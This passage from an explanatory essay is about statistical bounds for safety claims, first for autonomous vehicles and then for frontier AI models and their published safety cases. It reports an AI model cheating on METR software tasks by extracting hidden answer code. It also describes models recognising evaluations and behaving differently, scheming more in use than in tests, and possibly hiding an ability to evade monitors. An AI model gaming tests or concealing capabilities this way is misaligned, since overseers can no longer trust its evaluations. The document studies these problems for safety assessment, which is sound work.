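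Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven a distance of that order. EVwire reports the company's claim that it had driven more than 220 million driverless miles by March 2026 and was adding over 4 million a week. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in the summer. But the calculation applies only if those miles are free of deaths and the vehicle and conditions do not change.

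Researchers have mostly compared automated vehicles with human drivers on the more common crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) reports the newest peer-reviewed fleet results, which cover 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. According to Jang's summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

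In a more recent comparison, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. If the 64 crashes were independent, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate is about 0.99 to 1.63, which puts the reduction between 60% and 76%.

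The evidence on severe crashes is thinner. Waymo reports 45 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction. That implies about 3 crashes where 48 were expected. If the 48 is exact, a count of 3 is compatible with a reduction of 82% to 99%. The crash figures are Waymo's own, but even the lower end of that range would be a large improvement.

Such results can support a claim that a fleet is safer than human drivers in the places studied, but they don't directly support a target like the shuttle's, which would still require three million collision-free hours.

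### Starting from a partial belief

Engineers may need fewer test miles if they already have good reasons to trust the system. Ordinary Bayesian inference can include those reasons, but the assessor must state how likely she thinks every possible failure rate is. In conservative Bayesian inference, she states only what she can defend. Of all the starting beliefs that fit her statement, the method then uses those that give the lowest confidence after the test.

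Suppose the shuttle's assessor is 90% confident, before any test, that the miss rate is at most 0.1%. She wants to be 95% confident that it is at most 1%. If the test finds no misses, the worst case puts her 90% exactly at 0.1% and her remaining 10% just above 1%. After n encounters, the odds in favour of the claim are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.999/0.99)ⁿ.

The multiplier is the same as in the engineers' bet. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes 83 encounters. If she had started with only 10% confidence, it would take 569.

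Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to automated vehicles that have had some failures. If an assessor is 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate, the paper's formula requires 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million.

A single death changes the result, and the formula then requires about 1.6 billion miles, compared with about 435 million for the ordinary bound. The assessor also has to state the lowest rate she considers possible. Zhao and colleagues suggest 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since a tyre can fail even on a perfect automated car. In the worst case, her 90% probability is all at that rate, where a death is almost impossible, so seeing one counts heavily against the car.

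The initial 90% confidence also needs evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the record of similar systems and verifying simple safety mechanisms, such as one that stops the car. This could justify some confidence, but 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is a lot to assume before it has driven on a road.

### When the log omits the type of failure

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines how missing detail in the records affects such calculations. Its example is a safety monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned move or intervenes. The monitor can intervene needlessly or not intervene when it should, but the log may record only that it failed, not which error it made.

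The missing detail makes no difference until there has been a failure, but then it can greatly change the answer. Salako and Muhammad start with an assessor who is 90% confident that the total failure probability is at most about 10⁻¹⁰ per decision. That belief is compatible with thinking that a good monitor never misses a danger. If the log then shows a missed danger, the worst-case confidence drops to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it.

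She can avoid this with evidence that each type of failure has at least some tiny probability, such as 10⁻¹⁵, even in a good monitor. But if the failure comes after about 900 billion correct decisions, she still needs about 10 trillion more to regain 95% confidence. An assessor whose log doesn't record the type of failure would calculate that about a thousandth as many are enough, so the supposedly conservative calculation is more optimistic when the assessor knows less.

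Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest confidence. The numbers are illustrative, not from a real vehicle, and a result of zero probably reflects how little the assessor was willing to assume. The shuttle's engineers still have good reason to record whether each failure was a missed obstacle or needless braking.

The study also finds that, if there is any doubt about independence, worst-case confidence first rises as a run without failures grows longer, then eventually falls towards zero. An easy route in good weather can produce a long run of successes even when the failure rate is too high, so at some point the run is better evidence of easy conditions than of a reliable monitor.

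### Evidence that does not carry over automatically

Adelard's *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same software version. Zhao and colleagues show how an assessor can use some evidence from an earlier version if she can justify a belief about how the two versions' failure rates are related. They also warn against basing safety claims on a falling rate of take-overs by human drivers.

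The engineers can compare versions of a detector on stored recordings. If detector 3.3 misses nothing that 3.2 caught in 1,000 independent encounters, then with 95% confidence its miss rate is at most 0.3 percentage points higher than 3.2's. They can also run the new version in the "shadow mode" that Herd and colleagues describe, where it processes live images but does not control the shuttle.

Frequent updates also make it more likely that an unacceptable version will pass testing. If each of ten unacceptable versions has a 5% chance of passing its own test, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 40%. The engineers can allow a 2.5% chance for the first version and 1.25% for the second, halving the figure each time, which keeps the total chance below 5% however many versions they release.

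IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco, and 4% above in Austin. Collision Repair Mag adds that the Austin figure rests on about 555,000 miles, and that the study excluded freeways because Waymo did not use them at the time. At the overall human rate, 555,000 miles would bring only about two crashes, so the Austin result is weak evidence either way. An operator moving into a new city would be wrong to apply the 68% without new evidence.

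Field data can leave out failures. In service, the shuttle has no labels showing when a pedestrian was outside the region. If its other sensors catch only half of the misses, a recorded rate of 0.5% means a true rate of 1%, and the engineers' bet needs 664 encounters without a recorded miss instead of 332. Some failures are hard to identify even with a full log. When the shuttle brakes for an obstacle, somebody has to work out what would have happened if it hadn't braked to know whether braking was necessary.

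Crash reports have similar gaps. Jang used a language model to judge which crashes in the American federal database were serious enough to report to the police, based on descriptions written by the operators. The model judged 17.9% of crashes with a deployed airbag not reportable because the description never mentioned the airbag. Operators also record driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "none" as the driver, while its former competitor Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting only "none" for 2021–2024 gives 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's.

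Insurance claims provide a check that depends less on the operator's descriptions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

### Deciding in advance when to act

The engineers should set the limits for their indicators before service begins, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad month. (UL 4600 calls such measures safety performance indicators.) For the shuttle, the rules might be:

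| Indicator | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in one audited encounter per drive | A bet that the rate is above 1% reaches 20 | Withdraw the 1% claim |
| Share of encounters at dusk | 5% in any four weeks | Suspend dusk service and recalibrate |
| Undetected departures from the domain | 0.1% of encounters | Repair the checks and recompute the bound |
| Wrong labels that hide misses | 0.2% of a relabelled sample | Recompute the bound |
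| Changes to the model, camera or preprocessing | Any | Calibrate again before carrying passengers |
| Age of the calibration data | A fixed expiry date | Record new drives |

The first rule reverses the earlier bet, so misses now earn money. If the engineers bet on a 3% miss rate, each miss triples their money and each success reduces it by about 2%. If the true rate has risen to 3%, the alarm takes roughly 230 audited drives to go off. Because this is slow, the other indicators need to detect changes in conditions before those changes cause misses.

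This alarm is even slower after a long period of good service. After 1,000 encounters with ten misses, the money has fallen to about a ten-thousandth of a unit, and would then need about 900 encounters at the higher miss rate to reach 20. The engineers can start a new bet each month, but each bet has its own chance, up to 5%, of raising a false alarm.

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) found a much worse false-alarm problem on real streams of forecasts. Alarms designed for continuous monitoring went off in all 135 runs at every threshold tested, because the data did not satisfy the theory's assumptions. The automatic response to the alarms also did damage. The study recommends testing an alarm on clean data first. The shuttle engineers should also work out the consequences of a false alarm, since suspending dusk service for a day is tolerable but stopping every shuttle in traffic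 could be dangerous.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* notes that the share of uses outside the domain grows over time as roads, signs and vehicles change. The claim therefore has an expiry date. Suppose 600 drives without a miss support a bound of 0.5%, wrong labels add 0.2%, and uses outside the domain add 0.1% at first and another 0.1 percentage points each year. The total starts at 0.8% and reaches 1% after two years, so the claim expires then unless the engineers have new data.

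Withdrawing the claim also removes support from every claim above it. The safety case should therefore already include a more restricted service that does not depend on the 1%, such as one with a safety driver or a lower speed. In their framework for neural networks, Zhao and colleagues likewise recommend restricting operation while evidence is insufficient and relaxing the restrictions as confidence grows. To recover the claim, the engineers have to find the cause of the bad month, correct it and collect new evidence for the corrected version. They cannot delete that month's data and start again.

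### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Adaptive conformal methods recalibrate automatically after every encounter. In the version that Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, the target miss rate α stays fixed, but the method calculates each region using a working value α_t, which it then updates:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t).

Here miss_t is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the working value adjusts. A miss lowers the working value, which widens the next region, while a success narrows the next region slightly.

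The method needs no exchangeability. Adding up the updates over T encounters gives

average miss rate − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT).

The working value can go only slightly outside the range from 0 to 1. At 0 or below, the region covers everything, so the next encounter cannot be a miss, and at 1 or above, the region is empty, so the next encounter must be a miss. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the long-run average miss rate approaches the target regardless of how the data change.

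This guarantee on the average miss rate is much weaker than a bound on the miss rate in the next encounter. A method that covered the whole road in 99 encounters and output nothing in the hundredth would meet a 1% target exactly. All the misses could also happen at dusk, however long the method runs. The average can also take a long time to approach the target. With γ = 0.005 and a starting value of 1%, it is guaranteed to be at most 2% after 299 encounters, or about 150 hours of shuttle service, but guaranteeing at most 1.1% takes 2,990 encounters, or about 1,500 hours.

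The updates also require someone to determine after each encounter whether the detector missed, and service data usually lack that information. With 999 calibration encounters, two misses in a row would lower the working value to 0.01%, which is too low to give a finite region. The region would then fill the whole scene until the shuttle had completed 18 more encounters without a miss, which could take a long time because the shuttle would be unable to move.

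## What an evaluation without failures shows about a frontier AI model

The shuttle's engineers know its route, its timetable and its one job, so they can record a random sample of the drives it will make. Nobody can do the same for a frontier AI model, a general-purpose system that is among the most capable yet built. People use one model to write code, ask about medicines and carry out tasks on a computer, and some try to misuse it. Developers still test these models before release, and often report that the model never showed the dangerous behavior they were testing for.

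Suppose a developer sends a model 3,000 prompts asking for help to make a dangerous chemical, and the model never gives useful help. The zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of harmful answers, with 95% confidence. If users later send a million such prompts, there could still be about 1,000 harmful answers within this bound. Lowering the bound to one harmful answer per million prompts would take about three million trials without a failure.

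Even the 0.1% figure holds only if the 3,000 prompts are independent draws from the prompts that users will send. This assumption is much harder to defend here than it was for the shuttle.

### No domain to sample from

Anyone who reports a bound has to specify the population it covers. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the score that models will achieve on some risk measure in a particular deployment setting. A developer can list the settings it knows about, but customers connect the model to new tools after release. Engineers could assume that the stop-sign component always fails outside its domain. The same assumption about a general-purpose model would make the bound useless, because so much of the model's use could fall outside what the developer sampled.

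Developers often cannot test for the harm itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that nobody can see whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, so testers use substitutes such as multiple-choice questions about the process. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success proves the model has the ability, but that results predict performance only on other tasks from the same set. Real tasks don't come from that set, so the results don't predict how the model will perform on them.

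Test prompts also differ from real ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries. The benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, because those queries came mostly from ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this. A model could be harmful only on prompts that the benchmark almost never contains, so an evaluation without failures does not bound the harm rate in use unless the developer can show how the test prompts relate to real ones.

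Benchmark writers also produce many prompts from a few templates. If the 3,000 prompts came from 120 templates with 25 variants each, and the correlation within a template was 0.1, they would provide only as much evidence as about 880 independent prompts.

Finally, users can try again. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one. A person who rewords the request after each refusal may need far fewer attempts.

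### Testing for the absence of an ability

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, use a one-sided test for the claim that a model lacks a capability. The tester sets a limit p₀ on the model's success rate and tries to reject the hypothesis that the true rate is p₀ or higher. The test uses the exact binomial p-value from Learn then Test, with the model's successes in place of misses. A passing result means the success rate is below p₀, which is a weaker claim than saying the model cannot do the task.

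Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power to support the limits that their policy claims implied. For example, twenty trials without a success are compatible with a success rate of up to 14%.

Their sequential version of the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. But the shuttle engineers' bet, a test of the same kind, needed slightly more clean trials than a fixed test that allows no failures.

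Developers usually test for several dangerous abilities. If they test for ten, the Bonferroni correction raises the number of clean trials needed for each 1% limit from 299 to 528. A developer needs this correction if it plans to report limits for whichever tests the model passes. If it will release the model only after it passes all ten, 299 trials per ability are enough, because a model that exceeds the limit for any ability would pass that ability's test at most 5% of the time.

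### Kaur's limit on what a benchmark can show

Kaur's question is how far a clean result should shift someone's belief between two hypotheses. Under one, the model's harm rate is p. Under the other, it has a safer rate rp, where r might be one half. After n clean prompts, the odds in favour of the riskier rate are multiplied by

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

For the hypothetical test of 3,000 prompts, with p = 0.1% and r = 0.5, Λ is about 0.22. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher one an 18% chance after seeing no failures. The shift is modest because a model with half the harm rate would also fail at least once in most tests of this size.

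To bring Λ down to a chosen threshold τ, the tester needs about −ln τ/(p(1 − r)) clean prompts. If the budget allows at most N prompts, the lowest harm rate for which a clean result can be strong enough is therefore

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

With 100,000 prompts, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, this is about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms rarer than that, a clean result on all 100,000 prompts would not even halve the odds. Kaur's figures for larger shifts show how quickly the numbers grow:

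| Harm rate in question | Clean prompts for 95% confidence that the rate is lower | Clean prompts to cut the odds tenfold | Clean prompts to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. At 95% confidence, most are large enough to rule out a 1% harm rate, but none can rule out 0.1%. The right threshold, τ, depends on the stakes. For a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, τ is 0.01 (the last column of the table).

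The limit of 100,000 prompts is a guess about budgets, and a developer with automatic scoring could exceed it. But ten times as many prompts would lower p_min only by a factor of ten. Because nobody has reliable base rates, Kaur does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is rare enough to fall below p_min.

Kaur concludes that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single observed failure. A model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis, though less strongly than a clean result does. The ratio therefore compares two results that support the same hypothesis, and doesn't mean that the clean result outweighs the failure.

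### Lower bounds from harmful answers

Sampling may never produce a harmful answer even when the model can give one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that searches for such answers instead. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The algorithm uses patterns in the model's internal activity to extend the partial answers that look most likely to turn harmful, then adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds.

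The total probability of the harmful answers that the search found cannot exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, because it leaves out only those the search missed. This lower bound needs no confidence level and stays valid even if the search works badly. But if the search finds no harmful answers, the bound is zero, which is no evidence of safety.

In one experiment, the researchers asked a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens produced no harmful answer, and the usual binomial upper bound on the probability of one was about 5%. At one setting of the model's randomness, the search gave a lower bound of 0.00006%, so the true probability could be anywhere between that and about 5%.

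That lower bound refutes a claim that the model answers this prompt harmfully at most once in ten million times, but it is compatible with a limit of one in a million. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from another model's harmful answers that it "cannot be certified for safety", which is too strong unless the safety claim was that the model never answers harmfully. They also scored answers crudely, counting any that named one of three chemicals as harmful, even if the rest was a refusal. Each bound applies to a single prompt, and they leave distributions of prompts to future work, so the method cannot yet address a claim about a million different users.

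### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, mostly from the AI company Anthropic, tried to predict failures at a much larger scale than their tests. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the queries in use have elicitation probabilities p₁, …, p_n, the chance of at least one bad answer is

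1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n).

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, a test of 3,000 queries will almost always produce none, but a million queries will have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

The forecast depends on the worst queries, and a small test may contain none of them. The researchers therefore extrapolate:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
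2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and read off the score of the worst one.

They tested this on queries that a language model had written to extract instructions for 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, only 72% were that close, and the typical error was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error in a safety case because it understates the risk.

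Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword, the typical error was only a factor of about 1.5.

This is a forecast without a guaranteed error rate. Like RoMA's bell curve, the straight line is an assumption about events rarer than any in the data. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to deployments 1,000 times larger than the test. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt. A developer can use a forecast of high risk as a reason to add safeguards, but a forecast of low risk is weak evidence of safety.

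### Coverage under peer pressure

Conformal guarantees can fail for language models even when the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions so that their prediction sets contained the right answer 90.0% of the time. When they then showed the models an invented conversation in which several other "agents" all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell to 73.9%. Coverage was about 94% when the agents disagreed with one another or all gave the right answer.

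An attacker who doesn't know the right answers could still make the failure hard to notice by targeting the 10% of questions on which the models were least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%.

Hu and Su also tested a safety rule under which the system acts alone when the prediction set contains one answer and otherwise asks a person. The largest model they tested, Qwen2.5-32B, acted on the wrong answer without asking anyone for 71% of the questions where peer pressure had changed its top answer from right to wrong.

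Reweighting the calibration data cannot fix this, because it corrects for a changed mix of questions. Here the mix is the same, so every weight would be 1. Developers could calibrate on conversations that include misleading agents, but an attacker can then write a different kind of conversation. The models were much smaller than frontier models, so the size of the drop may not carry over. The experiment still shows that the population in a claim has to include everything the model reads, not just the question.

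### One test with three results

The scoring rule can matter more than the sample size. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and reports the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its "time horizon". The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

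| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, and the interval for the standard rule includes neither of the other two. That interval accounts for statistical uncertainty under one scoring rule, but not for doubt about which rule is right. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

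When a safety case claims that a model lacks some ability, counting cheating as failure is the less cautious choice, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. It may also have shown a dangerous skill by breaking into the test. The safety case should therefore fix the scoring rule in advance and report how much the result changes under other rules.

### Models that recognise a test

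Unlike the shuttle's detector, which cannot distinguish a test drive from an ordinary one, many language models can distinguish an evaluation from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both and asked which was which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how well the models would recognize evaluations unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly.

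*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, though a model may recognise one without doing so. Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and under 1% of real conversations. When OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test, its covert misbehaviour increased.

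Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in use. The rate in use is therefore

P_use = P_test − ED.

In one hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the safety claim is that it schemes in at most 10% of cases in use. If the differential, the test rate minus the rate in use, is −20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of cases in use, and the claim is false even though the model passed. More test prompts of the same kind would only make the estimate of the test rate more precise.

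The same problem affects the hypothetical 3,000 clean trials. Suppose the model recognises a share g of the test prompts and behaves perfectly on those, but otherwise behaves as it would in use. Dividing the bound by 1 − g corrects for this. If g is 90%, the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%, which permits about 10,000 harmful answers in a million uses. If the model recognises every prompt, the test gives no bound.

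### What better elicitation and real conversations can repair

Better elicitation can make an evaluation without failures much more informative. Suppose experts who adapt their prompts to the model's answers would elicit a failure from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. By Kaur's formula, if they elicit none, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to do the same for a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the experts would elicit a failure from 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, finding none cuts the odds only by a factor of 1.5.

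These rates are illustrative, and developers have to measure the real ones. They can estimate the 90% by running the campaign on a reference model they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate. The whole campaign counts as one trial, because each prompt depends on the earlier answers. The estimate will be too high if the tested model recognises the campaign and hides its ability while the reference model does not.

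Developers who elicit a model's capabilities before release cannot anticipate every later improvement. For example, customers may build scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and organises its work. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore asks developers who argue that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe to show a large margin of safety, which they cannot do if the model barely fails the test today.

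Sampling from real use addresses the mismatch between test prompts and users' prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or small beta tests. OpenAI has proposed taking real conversations, removing the last reply and having the new model write its own. This makes the test look more like real use, but the earlier replies still come from another model. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same model family.

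Past conversations also cannot include new uses that people will invent for a more capable model, or attacks designed after its release. Using real prompts does not make rare harms easier to detect. If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no harmful answer, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is still one in a thousand. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million conversations with no harmful answer. A model that met that limit while answering a billion queries a day could still give nearly 1,000 harmful answers daily.

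## Statistical evidence in published frontier AI safety cases

Since 2024, researchers and developers have published templates and sketches of safety cases for frontier models. Feakins and colleagues describe the vast majority of the analyses as qualitative, and report that none of the work they cite had passed formal peer review. A statistical bound could support some of the claims in these documents, but those claims would first need to include numbers.

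### Claims that need a number

*Safety Cases* proposes arguing that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It allows four kinds of argument: the model is unable to cause one, the developer's controls would stop it, the model can be trusted not to, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. Later in 2024, Buhl and colleagues proposed a version in which the developer argues that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) credits Buhl and colleagues with introducing arguments based directly on risk. In these arguments, the developer estimates a risk and compares it with a limit, so a bound on the risk is a natural form of evidence.

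Other sketches each address a single danger. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) considers models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns a training method meant to teach AI systems honesty by having them argue against each other.

| Published argument | Its claim | What a number would have to settle |
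|---|---|---|
| *Safety Cases* | The model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe | How unlikely, and over what period |
| Buhl and colleagues | The system is safe enough to deploy in a given way | How safe is enough |
| Balesni and colleagues | The system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming | How unlikely, and how often it may scheme in use |
| *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* | The system is mostly honest, and the setting tolerates some errors | How often it may be dishonest, and how many errors the setting can absorb |

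The debate sketch is the closest of these to the shuttle's argument, because it combines an error rate with a claim that the setting can tolerate errors. If the setting could tolerate one dishonest answer in 1,000, about 3,000 independent answers, all honest, would support that limit at 95% confidence. But someone has to judge whether each answer is honest, and those labels would be hard to defend because the sketch is meant for systems that may match or exceed people on many tasks. The system also keeps training while in use, so a bound for the version the developer tested would soon be out of date.

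### A score compared with a threshold

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, most of them about safety cases for AI. The studies often claim that a system is "no worse than" a baseline without saying how safe the baseline is or how many failures would be acceptable. Many do not say whether their evidence is independent, how recent it is or which conditions it covers.

Lee and colleagues' taxonomy places statistics mainly in "threshold-based" arguments. In one of its examples, an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the threshold of 0.25. The example gives no bound on the score, and a reader cannot tell whether it came from ten cases or ten thousand. They do warn that statistical reasoning is sensitive to biased data and to the assumption of independence.

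Their worked case is a pilot system for evaluating bids for government contracts. Two officials normally score each bid, and in the pilot OpenAI's GPT-4o replaces one of them. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the claim is that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, the average inconsistency was 3.0% between two human reviewers and 2.8% between a human and the AI. The tolerance was 5%.

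The case study compares this tolerance with a figure that it gives as −0.2% in one place and 2.8% in another, and whether the system passes depends on which is used. Suppose that each bid is either inconsistent or not, and that all results are independent. If the 5% limits the difference between the two rates, the system passes, because the 95% interval for the difference reaches only about 3 percentage points. But this tolerance would let inconsistency rise from 3% to 8%. If the 5% limits the rate for the human and the AI, the system narrowly fails, because five or six inconsistent bids in 200 give an upper bound of 5.2% or 5.8% at 95% confidence. Either way, the argument needs a sub-claim that real bids resemble the synthetic ones.

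### A cyber inability argument, premise by premise

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. Barrett and colleagues, who used the template as their test case, give its top claim as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk." The two sub-claims supporting it are that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that the model poses no risk of novel attacks.

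No statistical bound can establish either sub-claim as worded, because the upper limit stays above zero however many tests the model fails. Barrett and colleagues describe a weaker alternative, in which the developer claims that the probability of cyber harm above a stated cost or number of deaths is no more than a stated percentage. An argument for that claim would need at least these premises:

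| Premise | Where a bound could stand | Sub-claims it would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The list of attack scenarios is complete enough | Nowhere | Outside experts have searched for missing scenarios |
| 2. The test tasks represent the difficult steps in those attacks | A limit on how much better people do with the model than without it | The participants resemble real attackers, and the trial resembles real attacks |
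| 3. The model rarely succeeds at the tasks | An upper bound on its success rate | The tasks are independent draws from a defined population, nobody trained the model on them, and the scoring is right |
| 4. The testers brought out the model's full ability | A lower bound on how often the same methods reveal the ability in a model known to have it | The two models respond alike, and the tested model is not hiding its ability |
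| 5. Nobody will make the model much more capable after the test | Nowhere | The developer protects the model from theft, limits changes to it and sets an expiry date |
| 6. The model will not help with new kinds of attack | Nowhere | An argument about what such attacks would require |

To illustrate premise 3, suppose the model fails all 60 tasks in a test. If the tasks are independent, its success rate is at most 4.9% with 95% confidence. If the 60 tasks are variants of 12 basic ones and the developer counts only those 12, the upper bound rises to 22%.

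Even a tight limit applies only to success at the tasks. To estimate the probability of harm, the developer also needs to know how many people would try an attack, how often success at the tasks would lead to a successful attack, and how much damage would follow. The shuttle engineers similarly had to work out how a miss could lead to a collision, but they could at least stage misses on a test track.

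Google DeepMind's safety framework contains a similar inability condition for scheming. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as requiring that the model be unable to do effective "instrumental reasoning" (working out which steps would serve a goal) in ways that people cannot monitor. A developer could give a model tasks that require it to evade a monitor, and bound its success rate. Premise 4 would be the hardest to support, since a model that could evade a monitor might also hide this ability during the test.

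### Asking language models for probabilities

Without suitable test data, someone has to assign a probability by judgement. In the Delphi method, experts give separate estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues propose a version in which language models replace all the experts. They argue that outsiders could reproduce the estimates and could perhaps see the reasoning more clearly than with human experts.

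Barrett and colleagues also calculated how confident an assessor would have to be in each component of an argument. For a fragment of the cyber argument with seven components, 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, whether the assessor adds the doubts or multiplies the probabilities. By the same arithmetic, an argument with 100 components would require 99.95% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues expect such levels to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, though separate lines of argument for the same claim might help.

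They also distinguish confidence in an argument from a probability stated in its claim. They compare it to confidence in a weather forecaster, which should be 95% if her forecasts of sun have been right 19 times out of 20. Without a similar record of forecasts and outcomes, nobody can tell whether a language model's "99.3%" is calibrated. To show with 95% confidence that claims rated 99.3% are true at least that often, an assessor would need 427 independent claims, all of them true. The shuttle engineers needed 427 drives for the same reason, since the permitted error is again 0.7%. It is hard to see how anyone could collect that record. For example, a claim that no realistic attacker would benefit from a model may never be settled, because attackers seldom report what helped them.

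Reproducible estimates can still be consistently wrong. Language models learn from much of the same text, so a panel of them may share a mistake. If the errors of ten models had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), the panel would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent experts. A developer could first test the panel on questions with known answers, such as whether earlier models passed particular hacking tests. Good results would be some evidence of accuracy, but the developer would still have to argue that the panel is equally accurate on questions with no known answer.

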